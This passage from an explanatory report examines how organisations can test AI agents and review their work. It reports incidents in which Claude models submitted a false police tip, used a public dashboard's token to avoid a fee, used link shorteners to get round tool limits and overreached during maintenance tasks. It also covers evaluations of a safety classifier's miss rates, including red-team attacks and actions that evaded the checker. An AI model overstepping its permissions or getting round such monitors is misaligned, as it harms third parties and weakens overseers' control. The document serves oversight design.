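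Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the report at length. Anthropic acknowledged that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Whoever wrote the list was presumably thinking of deleted records and unwanted purchases, but a false witness statement can also do harm by wasting a detective's time or pointing suspicion at an innocent person.

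The tip did little harm because the police website's records marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators. This was partly luck, because police can't safely discard every anonymous tip. A frightened witness might also leave out a name and telephone number.

Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say they heard about it on 7 October, while Anthropic says it told them on 8 October, as soon as it had finished its technical review. The police had not known about the tip until then, and found it when they searched their records, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

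Most of the delay came before Anthropic found the tip, when nobody at the company knew that its model had contacted the police. Even a weekly check of the forms its test agents had submitted would probably have found the tip in July. The need to confirm what had happened might explain the nine or ten days between finding the tip and reporting it.

Anthropic took responsibility as a company, published the case, notified the agencies involved and briefed the White House. It also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch this kind of behaviour. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that US officials then said AI companies must tell affected parties about security incidents involving their models and fix the problems. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit that studies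 AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. Without Anthropic's own search, the police would probably never have learned who sent the tip.

### Other actions in Anthropic's report

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. The murder tip doesn't fit that description well, because nothing had blocked Claude. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content for its task. Training a model to stop at obstacles might therefore do little to prevent another false tip.

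During an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the required fee. A reviewer who checked only the resulting statistics could have found them accurate and approved them without learning how the agent got the data.

In another case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submission, according to Fortune. A person would normally take over at that point. Stan, citing *The New York Times*, reports that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them. The two reports may describe the same incident. An instruction to stop is only reliable if the software also prevents the agent from continuing.

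### Why nobody stopped the output

The table sorts the cases by cause. West Midlands Police appears twice because the force both bypassed a check and gave senior approval to a report with obvious errors. Deloitte's place in the table is inferred from the errors left in its report, since the firm must have had people read it before delivering it.

| Cause | What happened | What might have stopped it |
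|---|---|---|
| No review step | MJ Rathbun could publish to its own blog, and its operator did not read posts beforehand | Let the agent write drafts, but keep the blog's password from it |
| A step that people skipped | Some material in the West Midlands report bypassed the force's intelligence staff | Hold the report until the intelligence officer has signed it |
| A reviewer who could not or did not check | Senior officers approved the West Midlands report; Deloitte delivered invented references; Ars Technica published invented quotations | Give the reviewer a source for each claim, and time to open it |
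| An action nobody had classed as external | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police tip because its instructions did not mention forms | Block everything except reading, then allow specific actions |

Adding a reviewer would help most in the first row. In the second, reviewers already existed, and the force needed a rule that nobody could bypass when rushed. More approvals would have done little in the third. The West Midlands report had approval from the top of the force, and another senior officer who read it without a fixture list would probably have approved it too.

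The failure in the last row is the hardest to fix with human review, because nobody assigns a reviewer to an action they haven't thought of. Anthropic listed forbidden actions, so the model could do anything the list left out. A list of permitted actions is safer because it blocks whatever it leaves out. If the model had needed specific permission for anything beyond reading pages, it could not have sent the tip, even though nobody had imagined a murder inquiry. The Canadian guide takes this approach by letting agents only read and draft by default.

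Even "read only" can be hard to define. Anthropic also found that Claude had used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Creating a short link leaves a record on another company's server, so it is an external action, though usually a harmless one. If a water utility lets its agent open any web address, opening one might confirm a booking or unsubscribe a customer.

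Anthropic has since built software that blocked every case in its report in the company's own tests. That is a sensible minimum, but a filter for known incidents is easy to build. The murder tip happened because nobody had anticipated it, and the next incident may involve a kind of website that the tests don't include.

The remedies in the table, such as looking up a match, searching for a quotation or withholding a password, would each have taken a few minutes. The cases were still hard to prevent, because a reviewer would not have known in advance which of several hundred claims was false. Checking all of Deloitte's references would have taken most of a working day, and checking every factual claim in the 237-page report would have taken much longer.

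### How often this happens

Case reports can't show how common these failures are, because they leave out the outputs that caused no trouble. Even thorough internal searches can give very different rates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the incidents. It found the fourth in records that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found no other incidents as serious.

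Three incidents in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. Most of the records in the larger search came from work with no sign of internet access, so including them makes the incidents look rarer without making agents with access any safer. To estimate the risk of letting an agent send emails, an office would need to know how many times agents could have sent a harmful email, and none of these cases provides that number.

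The cases also can't show how often review succeeds, because newspapers don't report the errors that press officers correct before publication, such as a wrong street name. A detection rate calculated from published scandals alone would be close to zero, however good most reviewers were.

Suppose two offices each produce 10,000 notices a year. The first has an accurate agent and no reviewers, and it sends out 50 wrong notices. The second has a worse agent that makes 500 errors, but its reviewers catch 450 of them, so it also sends out 50 wrong notices. If journalists hear about one wrong notice in ten, each office has five news stories written about it. The stories would look much the same, even though the second office would send out ten times as many wrong notices without its reviewers.

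Whether a failure becomes public depends on who receives it. Rudge knew the professor's work, and Shambaugh had a blog and the technical knowledge to investigate an agent, but a resident who gets a wrong answer about a water bill may simply pay too much. Public cases therefore probably underrepresent small errors that affect people who can't recognise or publicise them. Mistakes are also more newsworthy when they involve AI. The canal story was a worse error than the West Ham match, but a human exaggeration is less novel than a football match invented by Copilot.

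Cases are better evidence of how a failure can happen than of how often it does. A single false tip is enough to prove that a list banning destructive submissions can let a harmful form submission through. The invented match likewise proves that approval by senior officers doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the facts. An organisation can look for the same weaknesses in its own procedures without knowing how common they are elsewhere.

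To learn how often its review works, an organisation would have to record both the errors it catches and those it misses. If the water utility's reviewers corrected 60 serious errors before release last year, and residents or staff found five more afterwards, the reviewers appear to have caught 92%. That figure is a maximum, because neither count includes errors that nobody noticed. If there were another 35 of those, the reviewers caught only 60%.

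## How much testing justifies less review

Before an office reviews less of its agent's work, it needs to know how often the agent makes serious errors when nobody corrects them. It can find out in six steps:

1. Write down what counts as a serious error.
2. Sort the outputs by type and by how much harm an error would do.
3. Choose the highest acceptable error rate for each type.
4. Have the agent do real tasks without releasing the results, and count its serious errors.
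5. Reduce review only for the types that pass.
6. Keep checking a random sample, and go back to full review if errors turn up.

The office should choose the acceptable rate before it sees any results. Otherwise it can always find a rate that the agent meets.

### Defining a serious error

Vets have a similar problem when they try to show that a country's cattle are free of a disease, because they can't test every animal and their tests miss some infections. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) lists four things to settle in advance: what counts as a case, which population the claim covers, what period it covers, and what level of infection the survey should be able to rule out.

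A water utility could settle the same four things in a few lines. A serious error is a wrong or missing street, time, telephone number or safety instruction. The population is road-closure notices, the period is June to August on the current version of the agent, and the rate to rule out is 1%. The definition of a serious error has to be clear enough that two people would classify the same notice the same way. If it is vague, a manager who wants the agent to pass can decide afterwards that an error wasn't serious.

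### Shadow running

In shadow running, the agent and a press officer get the same request and each writes a notice, and a third person compares the two. The office releases only the officer's version, so the agent's mistakes do no harm. Automation bias can't affect the officer because she never sees the agent's draft.

*From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a software engineering paper, uses "shadow mode" more loosely, to mean that the agent proposes and a person decides. That is closer to pre-release review, and how many errors it reveals depends on how many the person notices.

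The comparison can also miss errors that both notices share, such as a wrong street copied from the incident log, so the office should check some matching pairs against another source. When the notices differ, the officer's may be the wrong one. Conversations are also hard to shadow because no customer is there to answer the agent's questions. For emails and forms, engineers can connect the agent to a dummy system that records each message instead of sending it.

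Shadow running adds the least work before the agent takes over, while staff still write every notice. After that, someone has to write an extra notice by hand for each comparison.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent makes a serious error in a share *p* of its outputs, and that an error in one output doesn't make an error in another more likely. The chance that *n* outputs are all free of serious errors is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set that chance to 5%:

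(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, if *n* independent outputs contain no serious errors, the office can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n*. About 300 outputs with no serious errors therefore support a claim of "under 1%", and about 3,000 support "under 0.1%". *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact figure for 1% as 299 and traces the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

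The result is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) applies the exact formula to a common rule of thumb, which lets an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. Ten clean trials cannot rule out a failure rate of 25.9%, so they can't distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. This limit is not the chance that the eleventh action fails, which would be one in twelve, or about 8%, if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand.

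The test can continue after one serious error, but the number of outputs needed to support "under 1%" rises from about 300 to about 475, or to about 630 after two errors. The office should decide in advance how many errors it will allow. If it plans for 299 outputs, finds an error and only then extends the test to 473, an agent with a true error rate of exactly 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

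Planning a longer test that allows one error is often better, because a short test that allows none fails many good agents. An agent that errs once in 1,000 outputs has a tenth of the error rate that a 1% limit allows, yet it has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 299 outputs. In a test of 473 outputs that allows one error, its chance of failing drops to 8%.

Clean results also carry less information when errors are rare. Kaur calculates that 520 clean outputs shift the odds by a factor of only 1.3 in favour of an agent that errs once in 2,000 outputs over one that errs once in 1,000.

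### Choosing the acceptable rate

Even at a serious error rate of 0.1%, an agent that produces 10,000 outputs a month makes about ten serious errors a month. Taneja and Weber make the same point about a limit of 0.5%, at which 1,000 unattended actions have a 99.3% chance of including at least one failure. An office can set its own limit by deciding how many serious errors a year it could tolerate and dividing that by the number of outputs it expects in a year.

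The utility can also use the break-even error rate, below which review costs more than it saves. In the earlier example, where a review costs £20 and catches 60% of errors, this rate was 0.67% for public replies. For a minister's briefing, where an error costs £100,000, it is 0.033%. The table uses those two rates, with invented volumes and limits for the utility's other outputs.

| Output | Number a month | Acceptable rate | Clean outputs needed | Time to collect them |
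|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public replies | 3,000 | 0.67% | 450 | 5 days |
| Road-closure notices | 60 | 1% | 300 | 5 months |
| Drinking-water notices | 5 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 50 years |
| Minister's briefings | 10 | 0.033% | 9,000 | 75 years |

Testing on real work can justify less review of the replies and perhaps the road-closure notices, but not of the drinking-water notices or the briefings, however good the agent is. Those two are cheap to review because there are only 15 a month in total, and reading them all costs £300.

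Pooling the types of output would hide this problem. If the agent produces 3,000 clean outputs and 60 are drinking-water notices, the overall error rate is probably under 0.1%, but the evidence for the drinking-water notices supports only a rate under 5%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists apply the rule of three to subgroups such as older patients. An office should do the same with its types of output.

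### Why past approvals mislead

An office that has used an agent for a year may want to skip shadow running and rely on its records. If a reviewer found no serious errors in the last 300 outputs, the rule of three supports a serious error rate under 1% only if the reviewer would have noticed every such error.

With a detection rate of *d*, the chance that an output is wrong and the reviewer notices is *p* × *d*. The clean record puts a limit on that product, so the limit on the agent's own error rate is

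*p* ≈ 3/(*n* × *d*)

At a detection rate of 13.6%, which Anthropic measured among testers approving commands, the true error rate could still be as high as about 7.4% after 300 approvals with no errors found. The office would need about 2,200 such approvals to support a claim that the rate is under 1%. At a detection rate of 60%, it would need 500.

Vets make this correction routinely. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* accounts for the test's sensitivity (its chance of detecting a real infection) when calculating the probability of finding no cases. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* lists several formulas for showing that a disease is absent, all of which allow for tests that miss infected animals. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects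 were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked.

A lack of complaints is even weaker evidence than a lack of corrections. Regulators' drug safety guidance advises companies not to use voluntary reports from patients and doctors to calculate how common a side effect is. Residents are probably no more reliable at reporting wrong answers.

Taneja and Weber raise another objection to approval records. If a reviewer rejects the bad drafts and the office counts only the approved ones, a clean record partly reflects the reviewer's work, yet the office expects it to stay clean after removing the reviewer. They know of no way to solve this from the approval record alone.

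An office can estimate an agent's error rate more accurately if it also keeps the rejected drafts and measures how often its reviewers notice errors. Suppose reviewers corrected six serious errors in 1,000 drafts, and they catch 60% of such errors. The agent probably made about ten, or 1%. From the approved drafts alone, the office would have estimated that it made none.

### Measuring the detection rate with seeded errors

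A manager can measure *d* with seeded errors, but a small test gives only a rough estimate. If the reviewer stops 30 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate of *d* is 60%, but the true rate could be as low as about 47%, at 95% confidence. For a record of 300 approvals with no errors found, the upper limit on the agent's error rate is 1.7% if *d* is 60% and 2.1% if it is 47%. The cautious choice is 2.1%, but overall confidence in it may be as low as 90% because it depends on two limits, either of which could be wrong.

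The estimate also depends on which errors the manager plants. *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, tested an AI judge on 472 outputs with planted faults. The judge caught 90.7% of the faults overall. It caught 97.4% of citations swapped for one from an unrelated website but only 85.8% of altered values, such as a changed number, so it missed altered values more than five times as often. These rates are for an AI judge, but a manager who planted only the easiest kind of error would overrate human reviewers in the same way.

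The same test included 120 outputs that nobody had altered, and the judge flagged 14 of them. An office's own test also needs unaltered drafts, to measure how often reviewers stop good work. Somebody should check any unaltered drafts that reviewers stop, in case they contain real errors.

If software chooses which outputs a reviewer sees, testing the reviewer is not enough. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws across all of an AI agent's activity and counting those that both the AI monitors and the staff miss. Suppose a filter sends 70% of bad replies to a reviewer, who catches 60% of those. Together they catch 42% of bad replies, but a test of the reviewer alone would give 60%.

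Factories have an alternative that needs no invented errors. An ASTM standard describes "checking inspection", in which someone reinspects a sample of items after the regular inspectors have screened them all. A press office could have a second person recheck one in 20 approved notices. Rechecking finds the agent's real errors, but the second person will also miss some and may find too few to support a precise estimate.

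### Dodge's sampling plan

The office still has to notice if an agent gets worse after passing its test. In 1943, the statistician H. F. Dodge published a plan for catching the same problem on factory production lines. As *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes it, an inspector checks every item until *i* in a row are good, then checks only a fraction *f* of them. After finding a defect, the inspector checks every item again until another *i* in a row are good.

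Suppose the utility sets *i* at 300 and *f* at 5%, and the agent's error rate later rises to 2%. Each output then has a 0.1% chance (2% × 5%) of being both wrong and in the sample. On average, the agent produces about 1,000 outputs before a bad one is sampled. Those outputs contain about 20 errors, 19 of them in outputs nobody read. If the reviewer notices only 60% of the errors she sees, the average rises to about 1,700 outputs and 33 errors before she catches one. Sampling 20% instead of 5%, with a perfect reviewer, would cut the average to 250 outputs and five errors.

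An agent that sends 10,000 replies a month produces 1,000 outputs in about three days. One that writes 60 notices a month takes well over a year, so a 5% sample of its notices, about three a month, would be of little use.

Dodge's plan limits the average share of bad items that get through, whatever the quality of the incoming work. With these settings, if reviewers catch and remove every error in the outputs they check, the long-run share of bad outputs released would never exceed about 0.5%. A poor agent seldom produces 300 good outputs in a row, so most of its work stays under full review.

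That limit assumes the process is what statisticians call "in control". *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, by Derman, Johns and Lieberman, defines this as a constant probability of a defect, with each item independent of the others. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, but a different one that can be much looser. Suppose an agent produces 300 perfect outputs under full review and then only errors once sampling begins. Reviewers would find an error after 20 outputs on average, so 19 out of every 320 outputs, or about 6%, would be released with errors.

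A run of good outputs is also weaker evidence if the agent can keep trying until it gets one. Taneja and Weber propose letting an agent act alone after a set number of clean approvals in a row, with a rejection resetting the count to zero. They calculate that an agent with a 5% failure rate needs 392 reviews, on average, to get the 59 consecutive approvals that a 5% limit requires. They present this as the effort needed to earn autonomy, but it also means that an agent no better than the limit eventually passes. An office that wants 95% confidence should count every error since the last change to the agent instead of relying on the latest clean run.

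Going back to full review after every defect can be too strict for low-stakes work. ASTM includes a milder version, in which the response depends on how many good items separate two defects in the sample. Another version, for short production runs, requires fewer good items in a row. An office could use the milder version for typing mistakes in replies about repair times and keep the strict one for wrong telephone numbers.

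### Automating only the confident cases

Even if an agent's overall error rate is too high to stop reviewing its work entirely, some of its outputs may be safe to release unread. An office could release the outputs the agent is confident about and send the rest to a person. It is difficult to decide how confident the agent must be for an output to skip review.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, solved this for a related task, in which a language model judges which of two AI answers people would prefer. They start with a calibration set, typically 500 examples with known human preferences. They set a very high confidence threshold, count how often the model disagrees with people in cases above it, and calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, much as the rule of three does for zero errors. They then lower the threshold step by step and keep the last one before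 the upper limit exceeds the target. The model decides cases above that threshold, and the rest go to a stronger model or get no answer.

The user might ask for a guarantee of a 90% chance that the chosen threshold gives at least 85% agreement with people on the cases the system decides. In a test on ratings of real chatbot conversations, GPT-4 judging every case agreed with people about 78% of the time. Jung and colleagues' system decided 63.2% of the cases and met the 85% target in 91% of 1,000 random trials. When they chose the threshold from GPT-4's observed error rate, without allowing for chance, they met the target only 54.4% of the time.

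The confidence score also needs care, because models tend to be overconfident. Jung and colleagues got more reliable scores by having the model imitate several different human raters and measuring how much the imitations agreed. A press office could try something similar by having the agent answer a question several times and treating disagreement as a reason for review.

The utility would replace "agrees with people" with "contains no serious error", which requires a much lower failure rate. Even if the agent is confident about all 500 calibration examples and gets every one right, the utility can conclude only that the failure rate is below 0.6%, at 95% confidence. If the agent sends 6,000 replies a month on its own with an error rate of 1%, 60 wrong replies go out without review. The guarantee is also an average over the automated cases, so the utility should set a separate threshold for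 each type of output.

Reviewers would then see a queue with more errors. Research on visual search suggests this should help them stay alert, but people in Yan's experiment did not become noticeably stricter when a model handled their routine decisions. The office would have to measure the detection rate again.

### Graduated autonomy

Under graduated autonomy, an organisation relaxes approval requirements for an agent only after measurements show that it performs reliably, and tightens them again if its performance falls.

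*Soei* (2026) proposes five levels for coding agents, from suggesting changes that a person makes by hand to releasing software unattended. An agent moves up for one class of task at a time when its test results meet the requirements of the next level. It moves down automatically if a measure crosses its threshold in later tests or live data, for example after a model upgrade.

*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) bases an agent's promotion on the share of its outputs that a person had to correct. It calculates this share over fixed, non-overlapping batches, so each output counts only once. But reviewers who stop paying attention also stop making corrections, so an agent could be promoted without its work improving. The paper warns about this kind of complacency. To guard against it, an office could count a batch only if reviewers caught a set share of deliberately planted errors in it.

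Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, apply the idea to an agent that answers customers' emails. Human involvement falls as the agent proves reliable, while logs, limits and ways to reverse its actions stay in place. Cheng and colleagues don't say how many good emails would justify less review, and their example is an illustration, not a deployment or an experiment.

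The rule of three can supply the missing numbers. The utility might move replies about repair times from pre-release review to a 20% sample after 450 clean shadow runs. After the agent has sent 3,000 replies, reviewers will have read 600. If they found no serious errors and they catch 60% of them, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 0.83%. If the limit is 0.67%, the agent would have to send another 750 replies, with no serious errors found in the sample, before the utility could reduce the sampling rate.

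Taneja and Weber always require human approval for 13 of the 33 kinds of action in their system, including deleting a repository, changing who has access to a system and deploying software. They argue that "no clean record makes an unrecoverable action recoverable". This is sensible for an email to every customer, but it would be too strict as a general rule. An automatic acknowledgement can't be unsent either, yet a mistake in one does almost no harm. The size of the possible loss is a better test of whether an action needs approval than whether someone can undo it.

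### When the arithmetic fails

The rule of three assumes independent trials. Suppose the utility tests 300 notices, ten for each of 30 burst mains. If most errors come from mistakes in the incident log, the ten notices about each incident will usually be right or wrong together. The test then provides little more evidence than 30 trials would, enough only to support an error rate under 10%. Vets face the same problem when they test animals from the same farm, and Meletis and colleagues describe methods that account for it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that repeated attempts at a single task can't simply be counted as independent trials.

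An office should also count successful tasks rather than successful steps. *From Determinism to Delegation* gives the formula for an agent's chance of completing several steps in a row. If each of 20 steps has an independent 99% chance of success, the whole task succeeds only 82% of the time. A record of thousands of successful lookups and edits is therefore weak evidence that the finished notice will be correct.

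The test tasks also have to resemble the work that follows. Kaur lists this as a separate condition from a large enough sample, and adds that passing should reflect general ability, not familiarity with the particular test. An agent that handled 300 routine road closures in a dry summer has not shown that it can cope with a January night when 40 pipes burst and log entries conflict. The utility could test the agent on records of past storms, or keep full review on such nights.

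Testing an agent on ordinary requests, however many, can't put an upper bound on how often an attacker will succeed. The rule of three assumes that future requests are drawn at random from the same source as the test requests, but an attacker picks the request most likely to work and can send it repeatedly once it does. Stricter permissions help more against attackers than a larger test.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to judge an agent's actions while it works, because nobody can list all the sequences of actions a flexible agent might take and thorough testing costs too much for most organisations. This is convincing for an agent that can browse any website and run any command. It is less convincing for one that can only fill in a notice template and post it to a single page, because that agent can fail in far fewer ways. An organisation that relies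 on live supervision instead of testing should also have to measure what share of the agent's errors its supervisors catch.

### What should reset the count

Test results apply to the agent that was tested and the work it was tested on. The table lists suggested tests to repeat when the agent or its work changes.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or rewritten instructions | The test for every type of output |
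| New tool or permission | The test for every task in which the agent could use it |
| New data source, audience or kind of request | The test for the outputs affected |
| New reviewers or a much heavier workload | The seeded-error test of the reviewers |
| A serious error in released work | Full review of that type until the agent passes again |
| Signs of an attack | A review of permissions before the agent restarts |

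The utility can reuse much of its earlier work when it has to start testing again from zero. *Soei* relies on replaying earlier tests after each change. The utility could keep 450 past requests with carefully checked facts, run a new version of the agent on all of them overnight, and have staff check the new replies against those facts. It should replace some of the requests regularly, since staff who keep adjusting the agent's instructions to fix failures on the same 450 may raise its score without improving its replies to other requests.

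The office also has to know when the model changes, so its contract with the supplier should let it stay on a fixed version or require notice before an update. Otherwise, the first sign of a worse model may be an error in the 5% sample, after about 1,000 replies have gone out.

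## Evaluations run before review was reduced, and their limits

Anthropic has given the fullest public account of testing an agent before reducing review. It has made a classifier, rather than a person, the default approver in Claude Code. In Anthropic's tests, published in March 2026, the classifier missed about 6% to 17% of harmful actions. Outside researchers measured a miss rate of 81%, but their cases were harder and very different, so both results can be right.

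### What the classifier checks

According to Anthropic's account of the design, Claude Code's "auto mode" allows read-only actions and actions the user has permitted in advance with a narrow rule. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because programmers can inspect those later. It sends everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, to a classifier.

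The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of earlier actions, such as the text of a web page, because an attacker might have hidden instructions there. A first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second, slower stage reasons about the flagged actions and makes the final decision on them.

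Removing so much leaves the classifier without evidence it sometimes needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job 4127, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Similarly, if a press officer asked an agent to email "the reporter who rang this morning", the classifier would receive an address but not the call log needed to check it.

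When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. Claude Code asks the user to take over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the session instead. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, which includes sending code or passwords outside the organisation. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

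Allowing three blocks in a row also gives an agent three tries at a harmful action. If the agent proposed a different version each time, and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each one, at least one would get through 43% of the time. The true figure should be lower because the versions would probably be similar, but the miss rate for a single action still understates the risk from an agent that keeps trying.

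In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next.

### The March figures

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. Among 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside.

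The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the 52, but it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Anthropic therefore accepted more than twice as many misses in return for about a twentieth as many false alarms. For a programmer whose agent sends 200 harmless actions a day to the classifier, this reduces interruptions from 17 a day to roughly one. A utility that issues five drinking-water notices a month would rarely be interrupted even at the stricter setting, so it should prefer that setting.

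The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to about 30%. A bigger problem is that Anthropic drew the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. If the classifier also tends to miss the less noticeable kinds, its true miss rate is higher than 17%.

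In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. An office would have the same problem with a director who says "get this out to people" without naming the recipients. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

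### Outside attacks on the classifier

Before changing the default, Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spend two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. When Apollo tested it again, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Anthropic had seen and a second set it had not.

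The second set is the better test because developers can make a classifier catch the attacks they have seen without making it better at catching others. On that set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its original miss rate on that set was also 12%, its new rate would be just under 8%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

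A second outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran each of 72 attacks ten times, hiding instructions in material the agent would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded, on average, when Anthropic's latest models ran without the classifier or other added safeguards, so the models already resisted nearly all of these attacks. The test therefore provides good evidence about the models but very little about what the classifier adds. The attacks had also been tuned against an older Claude model. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

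### From research preview to default

Anthropic launched the classifier in March as a research preview and advised people to keep using it in isolated environments (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start in auto mode on every plan.

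On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week. This change matters more to a press office than the August one because people use those apps for more than code. But Anthropic notes that the safety data in its announcement is specifically for Claude Code, so an office should also test the classifier on its own work.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (23 November 2026) announces that Claude can approve finished pull requests where a team's policy allows it. Claude then replaces a person in reviewing code before release, as well as in reviewing individual actions. If Claude also writes the team's code, the team should plant errors in some pull requests before allowing this, to check whether Claude misses the same kinds of errors when reviewing as when writing.

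Even so, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on) themselves.

### Tests on ambiguous permissions

Ji, Li and colleagues published the first independent test of the classifier, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, in April 2026. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs, in which the user's goal was clear but the exact limits were not. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 142 overreached, according to a summary in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The classifier failed to stop 115 of them, or 81%.

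More than a third of the actions never reached the classifier because the agent carried them out by editing a file inside the project. Agents often did this when the usual command was unavailable. The published rates imply that about 51 of the 115 misses happened this way. An office could make the same mistake by checking every email an agent sends while letting it freely edit a spreadsheet that another program uses to send emails.

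Even among the 160 actions it checked, the classifier did not distinguish actions that overreached from those that the user had authorised. It blocked about 30% of the former and 32% of the latter.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a November test that ran the same 128 requests through newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, each with its own automated checker. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the overreaching actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%.

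In 132 of the 143 overreaching actions, the agent broke a rule that nobody had stated. In one example, the user asks the agent to delete old test files for a range of tickets, and the benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approves. The request doesn't specify whose files the agent may delete, so nobody could have learned the rule by reading it.

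Yang and colleagues then added one sentence stating the limits to each request and had the checkers judge the recorded actions again. Misses fell to between 8% and 26%, depending on the product, and the checkers also blocked fewer authorised actions. Stating the limits worked better on the agents than on the checkers. When the agents redid all the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no overreaching actions in 384 runs.

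Using a stronger model as the checker did not have the same effect. Misses rose slightly for both Codex and Qwen Code. For Claude Code they fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but the new model refused to answer every time an action reached the second stage. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so it also blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions in a separate set of tasks, up from 23. An evaluation that reported only misses would have shown the improvement without the increase in blocked authorised actions.

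These results come from cases that the researchers deliberately made ambiguous. The added sentences were complete and correct because they came from the answer key. A press office would have to write its own, such as "Email only reporters on the approved list, only about burst mains, and never attach the incident log." That takes a minute to write, but the writer will probably leave something out.

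### How the choice of cases changes the miss rate

The table shows miss rates for Claude Code's classifier in different tests. Anthropic updated the classifier during this period, so not all of the variation comes from differences between the test cases.

| Test | Harmful or overreaching actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, Apollo's attacks after the improvements | Not given | 7% |
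| Anthropic, dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Anthropic, real overreach by agents | 52 | 17% |
| Yang and colleagues, limits unstated | 24 | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues, limits stated | 24 | 8% |
| Ji and colleagues, limits unstated | 142 | 81% |

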